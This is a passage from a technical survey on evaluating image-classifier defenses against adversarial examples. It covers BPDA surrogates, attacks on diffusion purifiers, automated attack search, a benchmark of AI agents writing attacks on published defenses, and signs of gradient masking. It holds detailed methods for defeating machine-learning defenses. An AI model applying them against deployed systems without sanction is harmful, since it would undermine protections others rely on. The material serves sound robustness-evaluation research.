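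The inversion is easy to notice in this code, but other mismatches that produce the same kind of result are harder to see. High accuracy after a BPDA attack can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the surrogate is poor. A second surrogate, a gradient-free attack or a test with unlimited ε may reveal a poor surrogate.

### Defense-GAN

BPDA did not settle whether Defense-GAN is robust. Defense-GAN uses a generative network to produce a close match for each image, and gives the classifier that match instead of the image. It searches for the match by running gradient descent from several random starts.

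The defense's designers attacked it by differentiating through the entire search. Even with no limit on how much they could change each image, they fooled the weakest version on 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%. A working attack would have reached 100%, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of another digit.

Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generative network's own outputs that were close to the original images. The average ℓ2 change, normalized for the number of pixels, was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for attacks on the undefended classifier. These examples failed against the real defense because its imperfect search returns slightly different images.

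The second attack used BPDA on the real search and reduced accuracy to 55%, with changes of up to 0.0051. The remaining robustness might be real, or the surrogate might approximate the search too crudely, since the search can end in different places depending on where it starts. The first attack makes the second explanation more plausible because it shows that the idea behind the defense offers little protection. But a 45% success rate doesn't show that a better attack would reach 100%.

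### Preprocessing designed to defeat the identity

Once BPDA was public, designers could build defenses that violate its assumption that preprocessing leaves the image almost unchanged. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) preprocess each image by running an attack on a small external network trained for the same task. Starting from a random point, the attack takes 13 PGD steps to push the image towards the class to which this network assigns the lowest probability. Each pixel value may change by up to 0.2, more than six times the actual attacker's limit of 0.031. A second network learns to classify the resulting images.

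Researchers attacked a 13-step preprocessing defense with several forms of BPDA. Replacing the sign function in each step with a smooth curve worked when the preprocessing had only one or two steps, but not when it had all 13. They attribute this to approximation errors that build up from step to step. They also trained a network to imitate the preprocessing, but it did not generalize to new images, and attacks based on it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

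The identity surrogate gave the most informative result. Xiao and Zheng varied the external network and measured how far the average preprocessed image was from the original. With an untrained external network, the distance was small and the defense had 30.6% accuracy under the attack. Accuracy under the attack rose with the distance, reaching 80.5% with an adversarially trained external network. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 81.6% and 83.0% throughout.

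Xiao and Zheng take this as evidence that a larger distance makes the defense more robust. However, the same pattern would appear if robustness stayed constant and the identity became a worse surrogate. Their other attacks help distinguish these explanations. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for their defense and for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Xiao and Zheng's defense |
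|---|---|---|
| Transfer from another network | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 72.1% | 82.0% |
| GenAttack (gradient-free) | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| Best gradient-based attack | 42.7% (PGD) | 80.2% (BPDA) |

On the adversarially trained network, the three black-box attacks had success rates at least 29 percentage points lower than PGD's, so their failure on the new defense is weak evidence that it is robust. The transfer attack also succeeded more often on the new defense than any form of BPDA, the same warning sign as with thermometer encoding. The BPDA attacks must have missed adversarial examples for at least 2% of images, but the full number is unknown.

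*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) turns the same idea into a design rule that preprocessing should preserve the label, move the image far from the original, be random and be non-differentiable. The paper's best version compresses the image with a variant of JPEG, then randomly stretches or squeezes it cell by cell, which moves the pixels.

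They tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs, using attacks that targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. BPDA with EOT, averaging 30 draws per step, produced the target class for only 7% of the images, and accuracy under this attack was 58%. Most of the older preprocessing defenses had less than 5% accuracy after 50 rounds of BPDA alone.

The identity surrogate is reasonable for the compression but not for the distortion. If the distortion moves a pixel three places to the left, the identity puts that pixel's gradient three places away from where it belongs. The distortion is differentiable, so an attacker doesn't need a surrogate for it.

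Qiu and colleagues tried an attack along these lines. It ignored the compression, used exact gradients with EOT for the distortion, and tested each candidate on the full defense. The success rate was 40% after 50 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, which took about 20 hours, it was 90%, and accuracy had fallen to 8%. They consider the attack too computationally demanding to be practical. They also found that compressing the image twice raised the number of rounds needed for a 50% success rate from 59 to 538.

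The benchmark's definition of robust accuracy does not account for how much work an attack takes. Athalye and colleagues also reject limits of less than several thousand iterations as artificial. By that standard the defense failed, and the first evaluation missed this because it used a surrogate where exact derivatives were available. A further attack could run the compression on the forward pass and replace only its derivative, so that the search could use information the 20-hour attack discarded.

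### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purifiers allow a direct test of BPDA because its gradients can be compared with exact ones. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. The defense adds Gaussian noise to the input, which masks much of the adversarial perturbation, and the model then removes the noise over many small steps. Each step is usually differentiable, but RobustBench excludes these defenses because they are random.

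Backpropagating through all the steps takes a lot of memory, however, so evaluators often used BPDA and treated the purifier as the identity. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, report that most designers regarded this as the strongest adaptive attack. They compared it with attacks that differentiate through the purifier, using CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. DISCO, the last defense in the table, purifies images without a diffusion model.

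| Defense | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA overestimated robust accuracy by 33 to 52 points. Where the full computation did not fit into memory, Lee and Kim differentiated through a shorter process that removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They used this shorter process on both the forward and backward passes to craft adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the full defense. Replacing both passes worked here because the shorter process changes an image in nearly the same way as the full one.

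DiffPure's original evaluation did not rely on BPDA. It used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. DiffPure had 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shorter process. On another defense, SODEF, switching from the adjoint method to direct backpropagation reduced accuracy from 57.76% to 49.28%. The same network without SODEF had 53.69% accuracy, so SODEF appeared to help when tested with the adjoint method but appeared to do harm when tested with direct backpropagation.

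Later papers criticized these corrections too. *ADBM* (2024) objects that the shorter process still does not give the full gradient, and that an earlier attack with full gradients used too few iterations or EOT samples. Researchers also disagreed about which attack to use. Lee and Kim measured 63.60% accuracy for DiffPure with AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than with PGD and EOT. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also prefers PGD, because AutoAttack's version for random models had sometimes been weaker than the standard version.

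In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) computed exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and recalculating everything else during the backward pass. They ran AutoAttack for up to 100 iterations on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with ten purified copies of each. In the worst-case column, an image counts as broken if the classifier gets any of the ten copies wrong. The other column uses a vote over the classifier's labels for the ten copies.

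| Defense | Gradient | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The gap between BPDA and exact gradients is 16 to 21 points in the worst case and 33 to 37 points with voting. Kassis and colleagues explain that treating the purifier as fixed preprocessing works poorly because the diffusion model is itself a neural network with weaknesses. An attack with exact gradients exploits them by changing the input so that the diffusion model produces images the classifier gets wrong. BPDA with the identity finds changes that would fool the classifier if they survived purification, but the purifier removes many of them.

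Exact gradients are also easy to get wrong. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) attacked the same two defenses with what they believed were full gradients and measured worst-case accuracies of 36.91% and 31.05%, higher than the BPDA results in the table. Kassis and colleagues inspected the code and found that it purified the image in small time steps but computed gradients for larger ones. In other implementations, a tiny rounding difference in the time variable could build up over a hundred steps, and on one test image the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

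MimicDiffusion is the most extreme case. This purifier builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software leaves out the guidance when it computes gradients, so attacks had almost no gradient to follow, and the reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% in the worst case over 128 copies. Part of that drop comes from the stricter worst-case count, but accuracy was still only 25.78% under a majority vote.

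Researchers disagree about whether EOT is the right way to handle the randomness. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all purified copies blurs the gradient, and their selective attack concentrates on the copies that are easiest to fool. With corrected gradients, it reduced DiffPure's worst-case accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance and point to GDMP's majority-vote accuracy, which was 25.39% under the selective attack and 16.8% under the standard one. Each attack is stronger on one of these measures, so a benchmark that standardized on either could favour one of the two defenses.

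A 2026 result suggests that one surrogate may work for many purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes identity-based BPDA as usable for non-differentiable purifiers but ineffective for diffusion-based ones. The researchers instead computed adversarial examples on one differentiable diffusion purifier and tested them, unchanged, on eight others, including simple filters and JPEG compression. At ε = 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. One purifier can stand in for another because they all pass an ordinary image to the classifier. A defense that passes on a negative of the image or a string of digits would still need its own surrogate.

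## Whether attacks tailored to each defense can be automated

BPDA leaves several decisions to the evaluator. Croce and colleagues have promised to lift RobustBench's restrictions once a reliable standard method exists for evaluating the excluded models, and such a method would need a program that makes those decisions well. Researchers have since used search programs and AI agents to make the decisions. Both can break many defenses without human help, but their results are still too uneven to use for ranking models.

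### The claim that automation is impossible

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen re-evaluations that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to each defense. All thirteen defenses had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS), and the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every one substantially, using only well-known techniques. The original evaluators had suitable techniques but applied them badly, and many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how the new one differed.

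For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, guessed why the defense might fail, built a loss function to exploit that weakness, and revised the attack when it didn't work. Six pieces of advice recur in their account:

- Attack the whole defense, including its preprocessing, wherever possible.
- Find the one or two components that the defense depends on and target those.
- Change the objective if that makes the attack easier, for example by imitating the internal features of an image from another class.
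- Check that a higher loss really means a stronger attack.
- Try several optimizers, including gradient-free ones.
- Use a strong attack when combining the defense with adversarial training.

No piece of advice applied to more than seven of the thirteen defenses, and only two defenses needed the same combination. The variety is partly due to selection, because Tramèr and colleagues wanted each defense to illustrate a different idea and kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. Defenses submitted to a leaderboard would probably resemble each other more.

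Their evidence shows that no single fixed attack is enough. It doesn't rule out a program that tries many attacks and keeps whichever works, because success is easy to measure. Even a badly chosen loss, which can rise without bringing the image closer to misclassification, would show up as a low success rate.

### A program that searches for attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program and called it Adaptive AutoAttack. They took published adaptive attacks apart and let the program recombine the pieces. It can vary four things:

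- The attack algorithm and its settings. There are eight algorithms, including PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack and the gradient-free NES.
- The loss. There are five formulas, which the program can apply to logits or probabilities and aim at any wrong class or at particular ones.
- The layers of the model. The program can delete any operation whose output has the same dimensions as its input.
- The BPDA surrogate. The options are the identity, a 1×1 convolution, and a small network of two convolutional layers.

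The program computes adversarial images on the altered model but counts only those that also fool the original.

A 1×1 convolution computes each colour value of a pixel as a weighted sum of that pixel's own colour values. The two-layer network can also represent curved relationships. The program trains both to reproduce the output of the real preprocessing, so unlike the identity, they can adapt to a defense. For the defense in the previous section that rounds an image and turns it into a negative, a 1×1 convolution would learn a weight of about −1, which would give the estimated gradient the right sign. But a convolution applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so none of the three surrogates could imitate a step that combined rounding with a distortion that moves pixels by different amounts across the image.

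The search proceeds as follows:

1. Run APGD-CE with each surrogate in each possible position, then with each removable layer deleted, and keep the version of the model that gives the best results.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model proposes each combination on the basis of the earlier results.
3. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images, then keep the best four and test them on 400, and finally keep the best one.
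4. Remove the images that this attack breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

The first step may be a weak point because it relies on the cross-entropy loss. If a defense rounds its input and also saturates the softmax, APGD-CE may fail with every surrogate, leaving the program little basis for choosing among them.

### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared their program, Adaptive AutoAttack, with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models, adding BPDA to AutoAttack for models with non-differentiable parts. On ten models, Adaptive AutoAttack found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. On the other 14, the two programs gave similar results. Five of the 24 were leading RobustBench models, and on these the programs' robustness estimates differed by at most 0.08 percentage points.

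Yao and colleagues also report that the new attacks typically ran twice as fast as AutoAttack on those 14 models, not counting the time spent finding them. On the most robust model, AutoAttack took 818 minutes and the new attack took 226, but finding the new attack took another 761 minutes.

Five of the models had non-differentiable parts, and the table shows their accuracy under attack. "Reverse sigmoid" is a layer that distorts the output probabilities to mislead anyone trying to copy the model. The networks and defenses are named after their first authors.

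| Model | ε | AutoAttack with BPDA | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 4/255 | 2.29% | 1.96% |
| JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 4/255 | 0.59% | 0.11% |
| Pang's defense | 4/255 | 4.14% | 3.94% |
| Wu's network with JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 8/255 | 60.72% | 60.04% |
| Grathwohl's network with JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% |

The last two rows are the most informative because Yao and colleagues also attacked both networks without the added layers. Without them, Adaptive AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 60.01% for Wu's network and 5.16% for Grathwohl's. With the layers, its estimates were within 0.1 points of these figures, while AutoAttack with BPDA overestimated the robustness of Grathwohl's network by ten points.

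Yao and colleagues also tested the three surrogates separately on four of these models, using 50 iterations of APGD-CE:

| Surrogate | Thermometer encoding | JPEG and reverse sigmoid | Wu's network with both | Grathwohl's network with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5% | 9.6% | 70.5% | 84.0% |
| 1×1 convolution | 8.9% | 10.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% |
| Two-layer network | 3.7% | 14.9% | 74.1% | 86.2% |

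The two-layer network was the best surrogate for thermometer encoding and the worst for JPEG compression. It imitates thermometer encoding best because that encoding is far from linear. For JPEG, Yao and colleagues suggest that the trained surrogates overfitted to limited data. A benchmark that always used the identity as its surrogate would have overstated the accuracy of thermometer encoding by about 15 points compared with the two-layer network. (Thermometer encoding's output is longer than its input, so "identity" here presumably means passing each digit's gradient straight back to its pixel.)

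Attacks using any of the three surrogates left Grathwohl's network with at least 84% accuracy, while the full search reduced it to 5.24%. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the program's advantage over AutoAttack on this model to deleting the reverse sigmoid layer. A good surrogate for the preprocessing may therefore do little to reduce accuracy if another part of the model also disrupts the attack.

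These results are encouraging for rounding and compression, but the five models contain only three different defenses, all published by 2019. Athalye and colleagues had also developed BPDA for a group of defenses that included thermometer encoding and JPEG compression.

### How the result depends on the budget

An adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, whose output is full of jumps, kept 63.56% accuracy at ε = 4/255 against Adaptive AutoAttack with its normal time limit, and a similar 64.91% against AutoAttack. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The longer search took about 26 hours and running the resulting attack took another 38, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack.

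The number of attacks also matters. One model that rejects suspicious-looking inputs kept 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. A sequence of three attacks discovered by the program reduced this to 39.54%. A sequence of eight reduced it to 26.87%, lower than the 31.6% that the defense's designers had reached with an attack built by hand.

The program did slightly worse than experts on two other defenses. For the first, Yao and colleagues removed NES, the method already known to work, to see whether the program would find a substitute. It reduced accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the expert attack. For the second, a detector, it reached 3.07%, compared with 0% for the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

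Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their list of components can never be complete, so experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. The program also starts from scratch on every model, and its search doesn't account for running time, so it can waste hours on a slow attack even if a fast one exists.

### Attacks written by AI agents

A language-model agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack, so it doesn't depend on a list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this. Two of the five researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that called automation impossible.

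AutoAdvExBench contains 51 real implementations of published defenses. They come from 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code. The other papers' code could not be made to run, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. The benchmark also includes 24 defenses from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten the code to make it easy to analyze. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered within the usual limits. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

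The agents work in four steps, modelled on what a human expert would do. The table shows the number of real defenses, out of 51, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) completed each step.

| Step | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Write a working function from image to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Attack it with many gradient steps | 11 |

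Half of the 40 failures came in the first step, before the agent had computed any gradient, and many of these were ordinary software problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of the machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. A leaderboard could avoid most of these failures by requiring a standard format, as RobustBench's public model collection does by accepting only models written in PyTorch.

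Another 18 failures involved the gradient. In nine cases, the agent couldn't make the model differentiable, almost always because some component had no obvious differentiable version. In the other nine, it produced a nonzero gradient that didn't lead to adversarial examples.

One of these gradients was meaningless. The agent had written a custom gradient for a non-differentiable operation that returned the sum of the input pixels, which measures the image's brightness and is unrelated to the loss. If every pixel receives the same positive number, for instance, PGD brightens the whole image evenly regardless of how the network responds. An automatic check for non-zero gradients would have accepted this code, and an evaluator who looked only at the final accuracy might have concluded that the defense was robust.

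Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real defenses. In the version that Carlini and colleagues published at ICML in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the simplified ones. The best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Nobody seems to have published scores for models released in 2026, and the 2025 figures probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* reports that AI agents have since designed algorithms that outperform existing ones at attacking language models.

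No attacker could score 100% on this benchmark, because some of its defenses really are robust. The benchmark includes several adversarially trained networks. One of them, by Madry and colleagues, keeps just over half of its accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would not count as broken.

### What a leaderboard would need

The April 2026 review in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still found no single procedure that could handle both deterministic and random models, among other settings. This is weak evidence because the review covers only nine sources, but neither Adaptive AutoAttack nor *AutoAdvExBench* contradicts it.

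To replace AutoAttack on the models RobustBench already admits, a new attack must have no settings to tune and must consistently outperform AutoAttack on a wide range of models with a similar amount of computation. Adaptive AutoAttack barely improves on AutoAttack for the leading models, and it takes longer once the search is included. It would be useful mainly for testing models that RobustBench excludes, but its scores would have to be comparable across entries.

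Scores are comparable only if the search for adversarial examples is equally thorough for every entry, and equal time limits don't guarantee that. Adaptive AutoAttack limits the seconds per image, so a model that takes ten times as long to run gets about a tenth as many attack steps. A designer could therefore raise a model's score just by making it slower. Counting forward and backward passes through the model instead would remove this advantage. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, criticize published comparisons of attacks for using unequal numbers of these passes, which can make new attacks look better than they are. But even with the same number of passes, some models are harder to search than others. With a budget that was ample for most of the 24 models, the search missed adversarial examples for at least 45% of the images on the k-winners-take-all network.

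The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* were even less consistent. On MART, an adversarially trained network, the attacks of five agents left between 61.6% and 87.0% accuracy, and a sixth agent produced no valid attack. On a k-winners-take-all network, the remaining accuracy ranged from 2.0% to 58.4%. These gaps are much larger than the differences between neighbouring entries on RobustBench, so a model's rank could depend mainly on which agent tested it.

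Other people must also be able to check the scores. They can easily check a successful attack if the evaluator publishes the altered images, but they can check a failed search only by repeating it. Adaptive AutoAttack is fairly repeatable, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three runs. Carlini and colleagues published logs of the agents' individual runs as *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. The logs record what each agent tried, but nobody can repeat a run once the company that provides the language model has withdrawn the model. A newer agent would also produce stronger attacks, so older entries would keep inflated scores unless the maintainers retested them.

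Retesting is probably affordable. The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in 2025. At those prices, testing all 98 robust models that Bunzel counted on the main CIFAR-10 table would cost at most $367 in fees, plus the cost of running the models. An open-ended search is harder to budget for, since a single k-winners-take-all network took 64 hours.

The hardest requirement for automation is evidence that the search was thorough, because an attack can find few adversarial examples either when the model is robust or when the search fails. RobustBench already uses AutoAttack for one such check. It marks an entry as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers the accuracy left after the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. This check doesn't help when Square Attack also fails.

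The experiment with JPEG compression and the reverse sigmoid suggests a more direct test. An evaluator could add the component that blocks the gradient to a network whose robustness is already well measured, then check whether the automated attack recovers the known figure. The full search recovered it and would have passed this test, but the attack with the identity surrogate alone would have failed, because it left Wu's network with 70.5% accuracy, about ten points too high. The test assumes that the component adds no robustness of its own, since otherwise a higher score could be genuine. It is also unsuitable for a component like thermometer encoding, because the network has to be trained on the encoded images and there is no earlier measurement to compare with.

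## Models that pass the rule and still mask their gradients

RobustBench's first restriction requires only that a model's input gradients are "in general" not zero. A gradient can be nonzero and still not help an attack find adversarial examples, so a model can satisfy all three restrictions and score far above its true robustness. Researchers have several ways to detect this masking, but each can miss some cases.

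### A differentiable front end

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an image classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a direct path around its layers that designers normally add to help gradients flow. The researchers froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the training data. The learning rate was about 10⁻⁶, so small that the denoiser still returned almost exactly the image it received.

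The tests covered single networks and randomized ensembles, which pick one of three networks at random for every query. The table gives the accuracy of normally trained ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three networks, random choice | 2% | 76% | not run |
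| Three networks with front ends, random choice | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the front end stops only PGD, and the random choice stops only Square Attack. In an ensemble, the margin that Square Attack tries to lower also moves whenever a different network answers, which obscures the effect of the attack's own changes. An ensemble with front ends resists both attacks, although BPDA shows that it has almost no robustness. The identity surrogate works well here because the front end barely alters the image.

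The masking was even stronger when the classifier behind the front end had been adversarially trained. The last column of the next table gives the results of an adaptive attack, which computed adversarial examples on the classifier without its front end and then tested them on the complete model.

| Model and training ε | Unaltered images | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Adaptive attack |
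|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Ensemble, 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Ensemble, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The single models meet all three restrictions because they are deterministic, contain no optimization loop, and have nonzero gradients. Yet AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the first by at least 26 points and of the second by at least 17. The ensembles also meet the condition on gradients, and RobustBench would refuse them only for violating the ban on randomness.

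Training alone can also mask gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes masking in networks trained with differential privacy, a technique meant to protect training data rather than to resist adversarial examples. Boytsov and colleagues point out that this masking appeared only on MNIST and at low accuracy. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, is a more worrying case. Talluri cites Li and colleagues, who found that some training settings cause TRADES to mask gradients, which makes its robustness look too high.

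### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A defense from 2024 called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines several sources of masking. Its designers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, stack noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and pass them through one network. Several of the network's layers then each give every class a score, and an operation called CrossMax combines these scores:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate.
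2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score across the layers, so that no class can dominate.
3. For each class, output the third-highest result.

The output for a class therefore depends on only a few of the scores at a time, and a small change to the image can alter which ones. The gradient isn't zero, but it can change abruptly from one attack step to the next.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports how much each improvement to the attack lowered accuracy. The table shows averages over ten runs on 100 images, at ε = 8/255. Rows four to six each add to the attack in the row above.

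| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by a simple average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws per step, a different loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second attack used APGD and allowed changes of up to 3ε at first, then 2ε, and finally ε. The larger early limits gave it more room to find a promising direction. By itself, it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 13.8%.

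RobustBench would exclude this defense because it is random. But the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from replacing CrossMax while computing the adversarial examples. CrossMax is deterministic and has usable derivatives almost everywhere, so the three restrictions would not exclude a model for using it if the model had no random noise.

The defense had seemed credible partly because people could interpret its gradients. When its designers started from a blank image and adjusted it to raise the score for "cat", with no limit on how much they could change it, the result had cat-like features. Many robust models have this property, but this model had it too despite having very little robustness.

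The first version of the critique had a bug, which Fort found. Its attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the limit of 8/255 from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. After k stages, the total change could reach k · 8/255, and some perturbations were ten times larger than allowed. In the corrected version, one program saves the adversarial images to disk and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defense. An error in an attack can thus make a defense look too weak as well as too strong, although exceeding the limit is easy to detect by measuring the images.

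### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients in 2018:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

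Each sign contradicts something that should be true of a strong attack. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed the second sign, and that of Defense-GAN showed the third.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a model with none of the signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 76.31% after one step of PGD, 43.65% after 20 steps, and 59.17% on adversarial examples from another network. As ε rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. For images that the model still classified correctly after PGD, the researchers also tried 100 random points within the limit and found no adversarial examples.

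The ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) show the third and fifth signs clearly. Besides the ResNet-20 described earlier, which saw only clear bubbles in training, the researchers trained another on a larger set that included artificial marks close to the border between filled and empty. They then attacked it with APGD on 1,000 bubbles:

| Loss | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
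|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Difference of two logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the model appeared more robust when the attacker could make larger changes. A VGG-16 network's measured accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 64/255 and rose again to 45.3% at 255/255. In a related test with PGD, the second ResNet-20 had a zero gradient at the first step on 179 of 1,000 bubbles, so its gradient was non-zero for 82% of them. It is unclear whether that counts as "in general non-zero", but the cross-entropy attack was unreliable either way.

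The second sign is harder to use, because it appears only if the black-box attack is strong enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA on kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all the models, and the researchers concluded that these did not mask their gradients. But for most models they used only 16 random samples per gradient estimate. If all 784 pixels of a 28×28 image mattered equally, such an estimate would get only about 56% of the gradient signs right. SPSA would then usually be weaker than PGD even if PGD was working poorly. The paper's finding that one type of model, the Laplace RFC, did show masking is more informative, because it appeared despite the weak test.

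A surrogate gradient can provide a similar comparison. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defenses that compress and reconstruct each image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that computed gradients through the defense, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. Against a second defense, CRDR, attacks using the true gradients were the best or nearly the best at smaller perturbations. At ε = 16/255, BPDA with a trained surrogate sometimes did better, so a model's gradients can be useful to an attacker at one perturbation limit and less useful at another.

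Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues tested this assumption in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). They used Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD. With noise in its weights, it kept 60.60%, almost ten points more. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients per step with EOT, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, more than six points below that of the network without noise.

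RobustBench would exclude this model because of its noise, but a model can also pass the checklist for reasons unrelated to randomness. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies four defenses that showed no clear sign of obfuscation but whose robustness earlier evaluations had overestimated. The cause was an imbalance between parts of the loss. A margin loss, for example, depends on the logits of the correct class and its closest rival. If one logit has a much larger gradient, it mostly determines the direction of the attack. The attack still makes steady progress and succeeds when the perturbation size is unlimited, but its direction is a poor one within the usual limit.

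### Plots of the loss

Plotting the loss around an image can show why an attack fails. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the researchers measured the loss on a grid spanned by two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and a random one at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, but it still contained a large local minimum. Averaging over the random choices gave a more stable overall shape, with small spikes remaining. They concluded that plain gradient descent was unlikely to work and that EOT would help.

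Such a plot covers only two of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image. Plotting the first direction also requires an adversarial example, which an evaluator may not have if every attack so far has failed. A spiky plot is a good reason to distrust a gradient attack, but a smooth plot shows only that the loss is easy to search in those two directions.

The path of an attack is no better a measure of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, and recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 images per network. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks better, but it can't be used to distinguish masking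 from robustness because a model with masked gradients could also survive many steps.

### Planted adversarial examples

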